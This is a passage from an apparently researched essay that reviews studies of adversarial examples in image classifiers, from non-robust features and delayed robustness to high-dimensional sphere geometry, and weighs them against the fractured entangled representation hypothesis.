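Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) seem at first to contradict all this. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, they made hidden layers more "entangled" and got better results. But they use the word for classes whose images lie close together in a layer's activity. Their measure compares each image's distance to images of its own class with its distance to all images. For image i it is

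−log [ Σ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/T) over other images j of the same class / Σ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖²/T) over all other images k ]

where h is the layer's activity and T sets how quickly the influence of distant images fades. Suppose T is 1 and an image has one neighbour of its own class at a distance of 1. If a neighbour from another class is also at a distance of 1, the measure is 0.69. If that neighbour is at a distance of 2, it falls to 0.05.

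Frosst and colleagues trained networks to keep this measure high in the hidden layers while still separating the classes at the output. Accuracy on ordinary inputs improved slightly, and the networks' confidence on unfamiliar inputs became more reliable. Odd inputs were also easier to detect, because unusually few of their neighbours in the hidden layers belonged to the class the network assigned them.

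The researchers suggest that mixing the classes encourages a network to learn features that several classes share, which would fit Stanley's ideal quite well. A network that stores "wheel" once and uses it for both cars and buses will place cars and buses closer together than a network with a separate wheel detector for each. A network whose classes are more entangled in this sense may therefore be less fractured.

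However, a method can detect an altered image without classifying it correctly. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a perturbation that changes the label and moves the image close to training images of the new class.

### Robustness that appears late in training

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training ordinary networks long after accuracy on test images had levelled off, and tested them with adversarial attacks along the way. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist PGD attacks after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps its accuracy under attack was almost as high as its ordinary accuracy. The researchers, who had not set out to clean up representations, call this delayed robustness and saw it in several other networks too, including simple ones trained on MNIST.

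This setting is convenient for test 1 because it compares a network with an earlier version of itself that has nearly the same ordinary accuracy. The question is whether the representation becomes cleaner between the two versions.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a different set of neurons is active in each piece. Humayun and colleagues estimated how many boundaries between pieces pass close to an image, a measure they call "local complexity". It rose while the networks were fitting the training data and later fell, as the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered near the borders between classes. The networks became robust during this last phase.

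They compare each set of active neurons to a circuit. By that comparison, a network after long training uses the same circuit for an image and its slightly altered copies, where it previously switched between many. This resembles a reduction in fracture. But local complexity counts the bends in a network's function and doesn't measure its slopes. The score 50.5a − 49.5b, for example, has no bends but is very fragile, because its slopes are steep enough for small changes in a and b to change it a lot.

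When delayed robustness appears, if it does, also depends on the training setup. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity over a batch of images and is standard in convolutional networks, prevented or greatly delayed it. More training data and wider networks made it appear sooner. Strong weight decay delayed it on MNIST, although weight decay speeds up grokking in modular arithmetic. A method that makes a network generalise sooner, such as UFOs, may therefore not make it robust sooner.

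Most of these figures come from PGD with only 10 steps (100 on MNIST), and long training tends to increase a network's confidence, which is the condition for gradient masking. Humayun and colleagues did include one check with AutoAttack, and robustness rose there too. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) later proposed longer training as a new way of reducing adversarial attacks.

In the most careful follow-up, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with AutoAttack. They again saw robustness emerge late, in a ResNet18 without batch normalisation and in vision transformers, so weak attacks do not fully explain delayed robustness. But their perturbation budget for photographs was 0.0025, which is less than one step on the 255-step scale of an image file and about a twelfth of the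 usual 8/255. They also ran the gradient-based attacks for 10 steps instead of AutoAttack's standard 100. These results therefore do not show that long training protects a classifier against perturbations of the usual size.

Fahradyan and colleagues trace the effect to "massive activations", a few hidden-layer values that grow far larger than the rest. For example, if a neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no bias receives the values 1 and −0.5, its weighted sum is 0.2, so a small change in those values can push the sum below zero and switch the neuron off. If the first value is 100 instead, the sum is 59.6, and no small change can switch the neuron off.

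To test this, they set the four largest activations in a small vision transformer to zero. This reduced the share of its answers that survived an attack from 39.8 to 21.9 per cent, and its ordinary accuracy from 71.9 to 59.4 per cent. Removing four random activations made little difference to either. The large activations clearly matter, but because ordinary accuracy also fell, the experiment does not isolate their effect on robustness.

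If this account is right, late robustness has little to do with how a network organises its concepts. A few huge values keep the neurons from switching, whether or not concepts are divided sensibly among them. The neuron in the example also responds as steeply to its second input as it did before. In transformers, large values may also reduce steepness through layer normalisation, which divides all the activity by its overall size and so shrinks everything else. The theory of Fahradyan and colleagues does not include normalisation.

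A fairly clean test would compare saved copies of one network from before and after the change. Researchers could compute the fragmentation score of Sonthalia and colleagues for both copies, in the earlier layers as well as the last, and attack both with the full AutoAttack. If robustness rose while the score stayed the same, fracture would be an unlikely cause of the original weakness, at least for perturbations this small.

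## Predictive patterns that people do not see

The best-known rival to Stanley's explanation attributes adversarial examples to the images rather than to how a network organises what it has learned. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, although people don't notice them. Training rewards a classifier for using these patterns, and an attacker can then reverse them with changes too small to see. Their evidence includes an experiment in which a network learned to classify ordinary photographs from training images whose labels all looked wrong.

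### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It need not match a neuron or a direction inside any network. A feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still points the right way, on average, after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

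average of [ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is below zero.

Such a feature can be very accurate. Suppose the 3,072 values of a small colour image vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In one class, half of the values, scattered over the image, are on average 0.01 brighter and the rest are 0.01 darker. The other class has the reverse pattern. Nobody would see the difference, but a classifier that adds up all the values with the right signs classifies 98.7 per cent of images correctly. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.02, about five steps on the 255-step scale, can turn one class's pattern into the other's, which reduces accuracy to 1.3 per cent. Many small effects add up, as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, but the classifier's weights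 are the best possible ones for these data.

Under these formulas, adding a useless, fragile term to a useful, robust feature can also give a "useful, non-robust" one, as Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. The score (a + b)/2 + 50(a − b), from the discussion of Rutt's "cancellations", is an example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous, since every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all the data. A fault inside a network can therefore meet the definition of a feature of the data, so the evidence for predictive patterns that people do not see has to come from the experiments.

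### Removing the fragile patterns from the training images

One experiment asks whether different images can make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues began with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until its representation matched, as in the earlier experiment with pairs of photographs, and gave the result the training image's label. The result contains the patterns that the robust network uses. Whatever that network ignores comes from the unrelated image, so it should not help to predict the label. The researchers trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they made a second set of images with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The attacks in the table have a limited L2 length:

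| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images made with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images made with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

This is a problem for the idea that ordinary training tangles a network's representation and so makes the network fragile, because here ordinary training produced a fairly robust network. A defender of fractured entangled representation (FER) could answer that the altered images may also have led to a less tangled representation, but nobody measured whether they did.

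Later tests found less robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L∞ attacks. With perturbations of up to 3/255, the network trained on the altered images was 42.2 per cent accurate, about half as accurate as the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack at 4/255 and measured accuracies of 12.4 per cent in one setup and 3.5 per cent in another.

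To find the reason, they used the network that had learned from the altered images to make another set in the same way. These pictures looked like the ones made with an ordinary network, so that network had apparently gone back to fragile patterns. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features a network learns depend on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset. This seems right to me, though limited, and it is more compatible with Stanley's view than the 2019 paper is.

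### Learning from wrong labels

In their other, more famous experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each CIFAR-10 training image and used PGD to alter the image until an ordinary network predicted that class. They stored the altered image with the wrong class as its label. In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In another they always chose the next class in the list, so to a person the training set looks like slightly noisy birds labelled "cat", cats labelled "deer" and so on.

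They trained a new network on these images from scratch and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels moved by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 10 or 11 per cent. The last row is the most striking, because every training label was wrong for what the image visibly showed. A network that had learned from the visible shapes would call a clean photograph of a cat "deer". On CIFAR-10, the new network made that kind of mistake for only 16.2 per cent of test images.

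This is hard to explain if perturbations merely exploit meaningless faults inside one network. Suppose a network tells bright pictures from dark ones with the fragile score (a + b)/2 + 50(a − b), where a and b are two pixels. Measured from mid-grey, both pixels are 0.3 in bright pictures and −0.3 in dark ones. An attacker can make a dark picture count as "bright" by raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.01, which lifts the score from −0.3 to 0.7. The new training set then consists of dark pictures labelled "bright", in which a is slightly higher than b, and bright pictures labelled "dark", in which a is slightly lower. A new network could learn to compare a with b, which is useless on clean pictures because the two are equal, or to call dark pictures "bright", which is always wrong. Neither rule would beat chance on clean pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument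 in *Discussion and Author Responses*, the MIT group's reply to its critics. The new network can do well only if the perturbations contain something that ordinary photographs of the target class also contain.

One critic, Eric Wallace, suspected that the new network was just copying the old one through its mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it copies features, but replied that if those features didn't generalise, the new network wouldn't either. I find their reply convincing.

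The 43.7 per cent from labels moved by one class is better evidence than the 63.3 per cent from random labels, because a network trained on the random labels could have learned from visible features. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature's original value does not predict them, but the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards whichever label the image received, and a network can learn from that small shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier using only robust features. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 23.5 per cent after training on the images with random labels, but 6.8 per cent, which is below chance, after training on those with labels moved by one class.

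Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment with five sets of small medical images. The new networks beat chance on all of them, scoring 59 per cent on tissue slides (chance is 11) and 82 per cent on chest X-rays (chance is 50). The leakage that Goh found may explain some of these results, because the experiment used random labels.

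### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that one can also make adversarial examples without any such patterns. He trained ten more networks that differed from the target only in their random starting weights, and had the attack minimise

loss of the target network on the wrong label + average loss of the other ten on the correct label

The perturbation must fool the target but leave the other ten alone. He then repeated the experiment with labels moved by one class:

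| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target | Fools a newly trained network | Clean accuracy of a network trained on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

After his attacks, the new networks learned the visible shapes with the wrong names. These perturbations are what he called "just bugs".

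Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. The images are either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 then fooled it on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

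The black and white squares are the closest example in this debate to Rutt's heap of special cases. The task has one simple rule, and the network added about a thousand exceptions to it. Nakkiran attributed the result to the steep slopes needed to fit wrong labels, but did not examine the representation. One could check for fracture by comparing the network after one pass through the training data with the same network at the end of training.

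The MIT group, Engstrom and colleagues, accepted the results. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns, only that fixing a network's faults would not remove those that come from such patterns. They also noted that the examples that failed to transfer were the ones from which networks learned nothing. In their own experiments, architectures that learned more from the wrongly labelled images were also easier to fool with attacks generated using the original network.

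Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks find bugs by testing each successful adversarial example on four other networks of the same design. They counted an example as a bug if it barely changed the four networks' combined output, compared with the usual difference between images of the two classes. The table uses their most generous threshold, a tenth of that usual difference. Its last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that keeps the error low even when the weights change slightly.

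| Largest change to any value | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

So bugs are common among the smallest perturbations and nearly absent at the usual perturbation budget. They are also easy to undo. Random crops, flips and small rotations restored the correct label for about 86 per cent of examples made with Nakkiran's method, but for under 5 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples.

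The last column is relevant to the skull networks because the evidence for FER in them came from changing their weights. Making a classifier less sensitive to changes in its weights removed many of the bugs but did not reduce the weakness it shares with other networks. The average perturbation needed to fool those networks as well stayed at a length of 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. If FER resembles this sensitivity to weights, it may explain the bugs, but removing all of them from an ordinary classifier would leave it about as easy to fool at 8/255.

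Crawford and colleagues' method can't be used to distinguish a pattern in the data from a tangled representation that several networks share, since both would make the other four networks change their answers. The wrongly labelled images are needed to distinguish them.

### How useful are the hidden patterns?

Li and colleagues doubted that the fragile patterns should be called useful. They made two sets of altered images, one with an ordinary network and one with a robust network, and trained networks on each set in four ways: ordinary training with labels, contrastive learning (matching two altered copies of the same picture), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then tested how well a linear classifier could name the objects from what each network had learned, compared with the same kind of training on the original images.

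On CIFAR-10, images with robust features gave at least 79 per cent of the original performance under every training method, while those with fragile features gave as little as 31 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, fragile features gave 65 per cent when models were trained with labels but 14 per cent when they were trained to remove noise. Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even on the same architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that the fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

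I think the result is sound but proves less than the title suggests. A pattern can predict the label "cat" well and still not help fill in a missing patch of fur. The result does count against any account in which the data alone determine what a network learns, because all four methods used the same images.

In medicine, at least, the patterns improve accuracy. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training, which discourages classifiers from using them, lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 89 to 76 per cent. But it raised accuracy from 25 to 46 per cent on slides that were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. Patterns that help on images like the training set can evidently lower accuracy on other images.

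Predictive patterns that people do not see can cause errors even on ordinary photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on unaltered images. The standard network was wrong and the adversarially trained one right in 4.3 to 5.0 per cent of cases, and removing fine detail from these images corrected the standard ResNet-50 on up to 32 per cent of them. Any two classifiers that make different mistakes would produce some cases where one is wrong and the other right. The finding also fits the formulas, which require a feature to be right only on average.

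When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a misclassified image onto another photograph, the network gave that photograph the same wrong label in only 0.17 per cent of cases. These natural patterns affect the network's label only in combination with the rest of the picture.

### Data or organisation?

On the MIT account, fragility comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Ilyas and colleagues showed this for two classes with normally distributed data. The best classifier measures a change relative to how much the data usually vary in that direction, whereas a limit on the L2 length treats all directions alike. In the example with 3,072 values, the signed average varies within a class by only about 0.0045, so the attacker's shift of 0.02 is very large by the classifier's measure, at more than four times the usual variation. Ilyas and colleagues also proved that,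 for a given total amount of variation, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training makes the classifier use a blend of the two measures.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes the mismatch between networks and people as a difference in which images they count as, for example, a cat. It estimates that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs vary in about 20.

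A network can be fooled this way without being badly organised. The best classifier in that example computes one weighted sum, so it has nothing to fracture or entangle. A network with a perfect unified factored representation (UFR) would use the same pattern if trained only for accuracy, and the same attack would fool it. This example is a stronger objection to Stanley's proposal than the fragile linear classifiers of 2013 and 2014, because those classifiers may have had bad weights.

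Stanley's main prediction is that tidying up a classifier's representation without losing accuracy should make it harder to fool. If fragility instead comes from patterns that the classifier needs for its accuracy, tidying should leave it about as easy to fool. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. On such data, a training method that favours tidy solutions might find the robust classifier.

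I expect that both accounts are partly right, but that the data accounts for most of what attackers exploit at the usual budgets. One could test this by training networks with and without the unified factored organizers of Sheppard and colleagues, attacking them at several budgets, and counting bugs and shared weaknesses separately. If the bugs became rarer but the shared weaknesses did not, FER would be a minor cause of adversarial examples.

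### The superposition reading of the wrong labels

Gorton and Lewis briefly explain the experiment with wrong labels by saying that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. For example, an attack that makes the original network classify a bird as a cat might add traces of wheels and grass, because these overlap with that network's direction for cats. Clean photographs of cats contain no wheels, so the traces can help a new network classify them only if they also activate its direction for cats, so that it learns to connect that direction with the label "cat".

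This explanation works if the two networks arrange their features similarly, as networks trained on the same data sometimes do. It also accounts for Nakkiran's bugs, which would exploit overlaps found in only one network. So far, it predicts nothing that the MIT account does not, and it requires the extra assumption that networks share feature arrangements.

The two readings differ on how well a new network whose features don't overlap should learn from the wrongly labelled images. It should learn as well as any other network on the MIT account, because clean photographs contain the pattern, but should learn little on the superposition reading.

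An experimenter could run a clean version of this test on the largest-sum task of Stevinson and colleagues. If the inputs are independent, the numbers that belong to a third class carry no information about which of two other classes has the larger sum. The experimenter could restrict the attack to those numbers, assign the wrong labels at random, and train new networks on the result. Some networks would keep the original network's feature directions and others would get different ones. If only those with the original directions went on to classify clean inputs correctly, interference would be enough to produce the effect without any hidden pattern in the data.

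## Fragility in untrained networks, simple geometry and brains

Mathematicians have proved that networks with their original random weights are fragile, as the linear classifiers of 2013 and 2014 were. Adversarial examples therefore cannot come only from the way training organises a network. Fragility also appears in a geometric task much simpler than recognising photographs, and to some extent in the brains of monkeys and people, which Stanley expects to be better organised than artificial networks.

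### Networks that have learned nothing

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, studied networks with independent random weights and a single output, whose sign serves as the answer. They proved that for any given input x, a small step along the gradient almost certainly flips the sign. If the input has d values, the step has a length of about

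‖x‖ / √d

multiplied by a constant that grows with the network's depth. For an image with 150,528 values, 1/√d is about 0.26 per cent.

A random weighted sum w·x shows where the √d comes from. Suppose x has d values of size 1, so its length is √d, and the weights have a typical size of 1/√d, so the length of w is about 1. The terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total that is typically about 1 in size. Moving x a distance of about 1 along w, in the direction that shrinks the total, brings the total to zero, and that distance is only about 1/√d of the length of x.

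A deep ReLU network without biases behaves similarly because its output at any point is the gradient there multiplied by the input, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient is not too short and points in a random direction, so the output is small relative to the length of the input. They then show that the gradient hardly changes over the distance of the attack, because the units that switch on or off along the way have little effect on it when the layers are wide enough.

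In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar result for random convolutional networks of fixed depth. A single gradient step of the same relative size flips the answer with at least 95 per cent probability. Their proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

These theorems describe how steeply an untrained network's output changes with its input, not how often it makes mistakes, because the network has not yet learned to classify correctly. Training can raise the score of the correct class far above the others and make the network less linear. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that image classifiers do not, at least along the direction of an attack.

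Some of the initial randomness may survive training. Gradient descent changes the weights of a first-layer neuron only by adding multiples of the training images. If two pixels a and b are equal in every training image, each update changes their weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value. The neuron therefore keeps a random response to a − b unless weight decay removes it. Real photographs vary at least a little in almost every direction, so this probably explains only part of the fragility of classifiers trained on them.

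### Are random weights the worst tangle of all?

A defender of the fractured entangled representation (FER) hypothesis could argue that the result supports it instead. In a random network, every neuron mixes all its inputs, and changing one weight disturbs the whole output in a meaningless way. If that is the most entangled network possible, Stanley would predict its fragility.

This reply uses the term too broadly. Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis is about networks trained towards an objective, and a random network has learned no functions that could be entangled.

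More mixing also does not make random networks more fragile. A single random weighted sum has no hidden layers, yet its answer flips at the same relative distance of about 1/√d. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, the output becomes almost the same for every input. An attacker can hardly change the output of such a network, despite its many more random layers, but the network is also useless as a classifier.

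The random networks are therefore evidence against the strong reading of Stanley's remark. The trained linear classifiers are stronger evidence, because they had a task and performed it well.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced photographs with points whose correct label is always known. Each input is a list of 500 numbers giving a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one with a radius of 1 and the other 1.3. The task is to identify which sphere the point is on. The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

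They attacked it with PGD, but returned the point to its original sphere after every step so that the correct answer could not change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Almost every point was therefore close to an error, even though errors were too rare to turn up in 20 million tries. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

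The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains this. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all of the sphere's surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of the inner sphere wrong. Those errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around the pole. A cap with 1 per cent of the surface reaches down to a height of 2.33/√n, or 0.10, above the equator, so even then most points are only about 0.10 from an error.

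The number 2.33 comes from the normal distribution, which exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives the greatest possible average distance for other cases:

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | n = 500 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.094 | 0.013 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs on datasets of various sizes, and the measured distances were close to this limit whenever errors were common enough to count. The very accurate network described above is a partial exception. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the limit would be 0.23, but its errors were only 0.18 away, so geometry does not seem to explain all of its fragility.

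### Wrong numbers that add up to the right answer

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with a single hidden layer that squares its weighted sums. After a rotation of the input, its score is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

and a positive score means "outer sphere". The network is right everywhere if every α is between 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of new training points, it learned such a solution and had no adversarial examples. With a fixed set of a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but well over half of its coefficients were outside the range.

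Wrong coefficients can average out. Suppose half of them are 1.2 and half are 0.4. A typical point on the inner sphere has half of its squared length in each group, so the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the network gives the right answer. An attacker can move the point by about 0.26 along the sphere until three quarters of its squared length is in the first group. The sum is then 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and moving any further in that direction makes the answer wrong. A random point would almost never have that much of its squared length in the first group.

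This closely resembles Rutt's picture of a network that works because its errors cancel. The tidy solution gives every direction the same coefficient, as a unified factored representation (UFR) presumably would, and classifies every point on both spheres correctly. The theorem does not rule this solution out, because it shows only that any errors a classifier makes are nearby. The geometric explanation and Stanley's are therefore compatible in this task, since a disorganised solution leaves a few errors and geometry puts them close to every point.

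*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another simple solution for the spheres, a robust classifier that links two points if the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above √2 ≈ 1.41. Random points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, so they form one large cluster, while those on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and remain isolated.

However, ordinary training does not always preserve a correct solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network with correct coefficients and then trained it, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, even though the average loss kept falling.

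### Why photographs may be different

The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to classes that are spread unevenly, whatever the shape of the boundary between them. But its guarantee weakens if a class occupies a tiny part of the sphere, and photographs of cats are surely a tiny part of all possible images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) uses an example on a sphere in 100 dimensions to show that a classifier can be quite robust when both classes are concentrated in small regions.

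Gilmer and colleagues found the same problem with handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of MNIST images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the others. A real convolutional network misclassified 0.7 per cent of images, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier that makes about as many mistakes but takes changes about five times as large to fool. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, and the digit figures support that.

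### How much of image space a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that depends on the network as well as the data. They argue that the region of images a network classifies as "cat" with high confidence extends in so many directions that any picture of a dog is close to it.

They define the region for a class as all images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 for that class. To sample it, they start with random pixel values, follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9, and repeat this up to a million times. They then measure how many directions the resulting images vary in, using the participation ratio:

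(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. If one direction has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1, the ratio is only 3.6.

The figure of 3,060 dimensions given earlier for a standard CIFAR-10 network is such a ratio. The same measure gives about 10 for real photographs of one class, while the earlier figure of 20 comes from a second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 in the most robust ones. The paper plots this negative correlation but gives no coefficient. The decline was very uneven, and a network with 43 per cent robust accuracy still had ratios of roughly 1,400 to 3,000, depending on the class. In one of the most robust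 networks, the classes with the lowest ratios produced a few samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

The measure behind this correlation is partly circular. A million images of random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's. That network is so easy to fool that the search barely has to change the noise, so the final images vary in about as many directions as the noise did. The search has to change the noise much more to fool a robust network, so a low ratio may be as much a result of robustness as a cause of it.

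The comparison with photographs also isn't quite fair, because the figure of ten covers only photographs that exist, not every image people would call a cat. A cat image with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat, so the region people would accept also extends in all 3,072 directions, though perhaps not very far in most of them. Reznik and colleagues add that classifiers learn to tell objects from one another, not from meaningless patterns, so confident answers on such patterns are only indirect evidence about the boundary between two classes.

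Large regions are better understood as a description of fragility than as a rival explanation to FER. Fracture could produce them if a network had a separate cat detector for each context and each detector accepted its own set of strange images. But a single weighted sum can accept half of all possible images without being fractured. CLIP is harder for FER to explain. Sonthalia and colleagues found much less fragmentation in CLIP than in a supervised vision transformer, yet Salvatore and colleagues measured a ratio of about 2,650 for CLIP on small images. With larger images, the region for a prompt of random letters was about as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

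An experimenter could measure the regions of networks trained with and without a unified factored organizer. The search should start from photographs of other classes, so that random noise does not determine the result.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Stanley's proposal would gain some support if a better-organised visual system were also harder to fool. In the interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he guessed that his own brain is closer to a UFR than a large language model is, and called the difference a matter of degree. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people might have cleaner representations because they can ignore material they are not ready to learn and reorganise what they already know.

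In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how sensitive neurons are to small image changes. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Each site picked up signals from one or a few neurons.

Nobody can calculate gradients through a living brain, so the researchers attacked a stand-in. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict the responses at the 21 sites, computed perturbations that should change the predicted responses most, and showed the altered images to the monkey. The real responses then helped to improve the model for the next day. After six days, they calculated

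sensitivity = largest change in response within the limit / usual variation across ordinary images

The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the output of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than similar units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites could be more sensitive than measured, because the stand-in was imperfect and may have missed the most damaging perturbations.

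The perturbations were small. When the L2 length was 1, people judging whether an image had changed were right 51 per cent of the time, and chance was 50. Perturbations with an average length of about 4 made a picture from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its most preferred category. At one site a length of 2.5 was enough, the same as the average length that fooled AlexNet in 2013. At a length of 10, the altered pictures produced stronger responses than pictures from the most preferred category, although they usually did not look like that category.

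A change in one site's response does not necessarily mean the monkey will make a mistake. Guo and colleagues suggest that a later stage, or the neurons as a group, may correct such disturbances. They also raise the possibility that primates are easier to fool than people assume, and that nobody has searched hard enough for the right images.

### Perturbations made for machines and shown to people

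People respond slightly to perturbations designed to fool networks. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered copies of one photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In two of the experiments, the photograph showed something else. Participants could look for as long as they liked, and the limit on changes to each pixel value ranged from 2 to 16 steps on the 255-step scale.

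Participants chose the copy that networks scored as more cat-like a few percentage points more often than chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 3 to 5 points in one experiment and 5 to 7 points in two others, each with almost 400 participants. In one of these, the alternative was a copy with the same perturbation flipped from left to right, so the amount of noise alone cannot explain the preference. The bias also grew with the size of the perturbation.

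This is far from fooling people the way networks are fooled. Participants had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and choosing one does not mean they saw a cat in it. In a separate experiment, where participants saw each image only briefly, the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with flipped versions of the same perturbations. But these perturbations were much larger, up to 32 steps, and the researchers concede that the changes may have hidden useful parts of the image.

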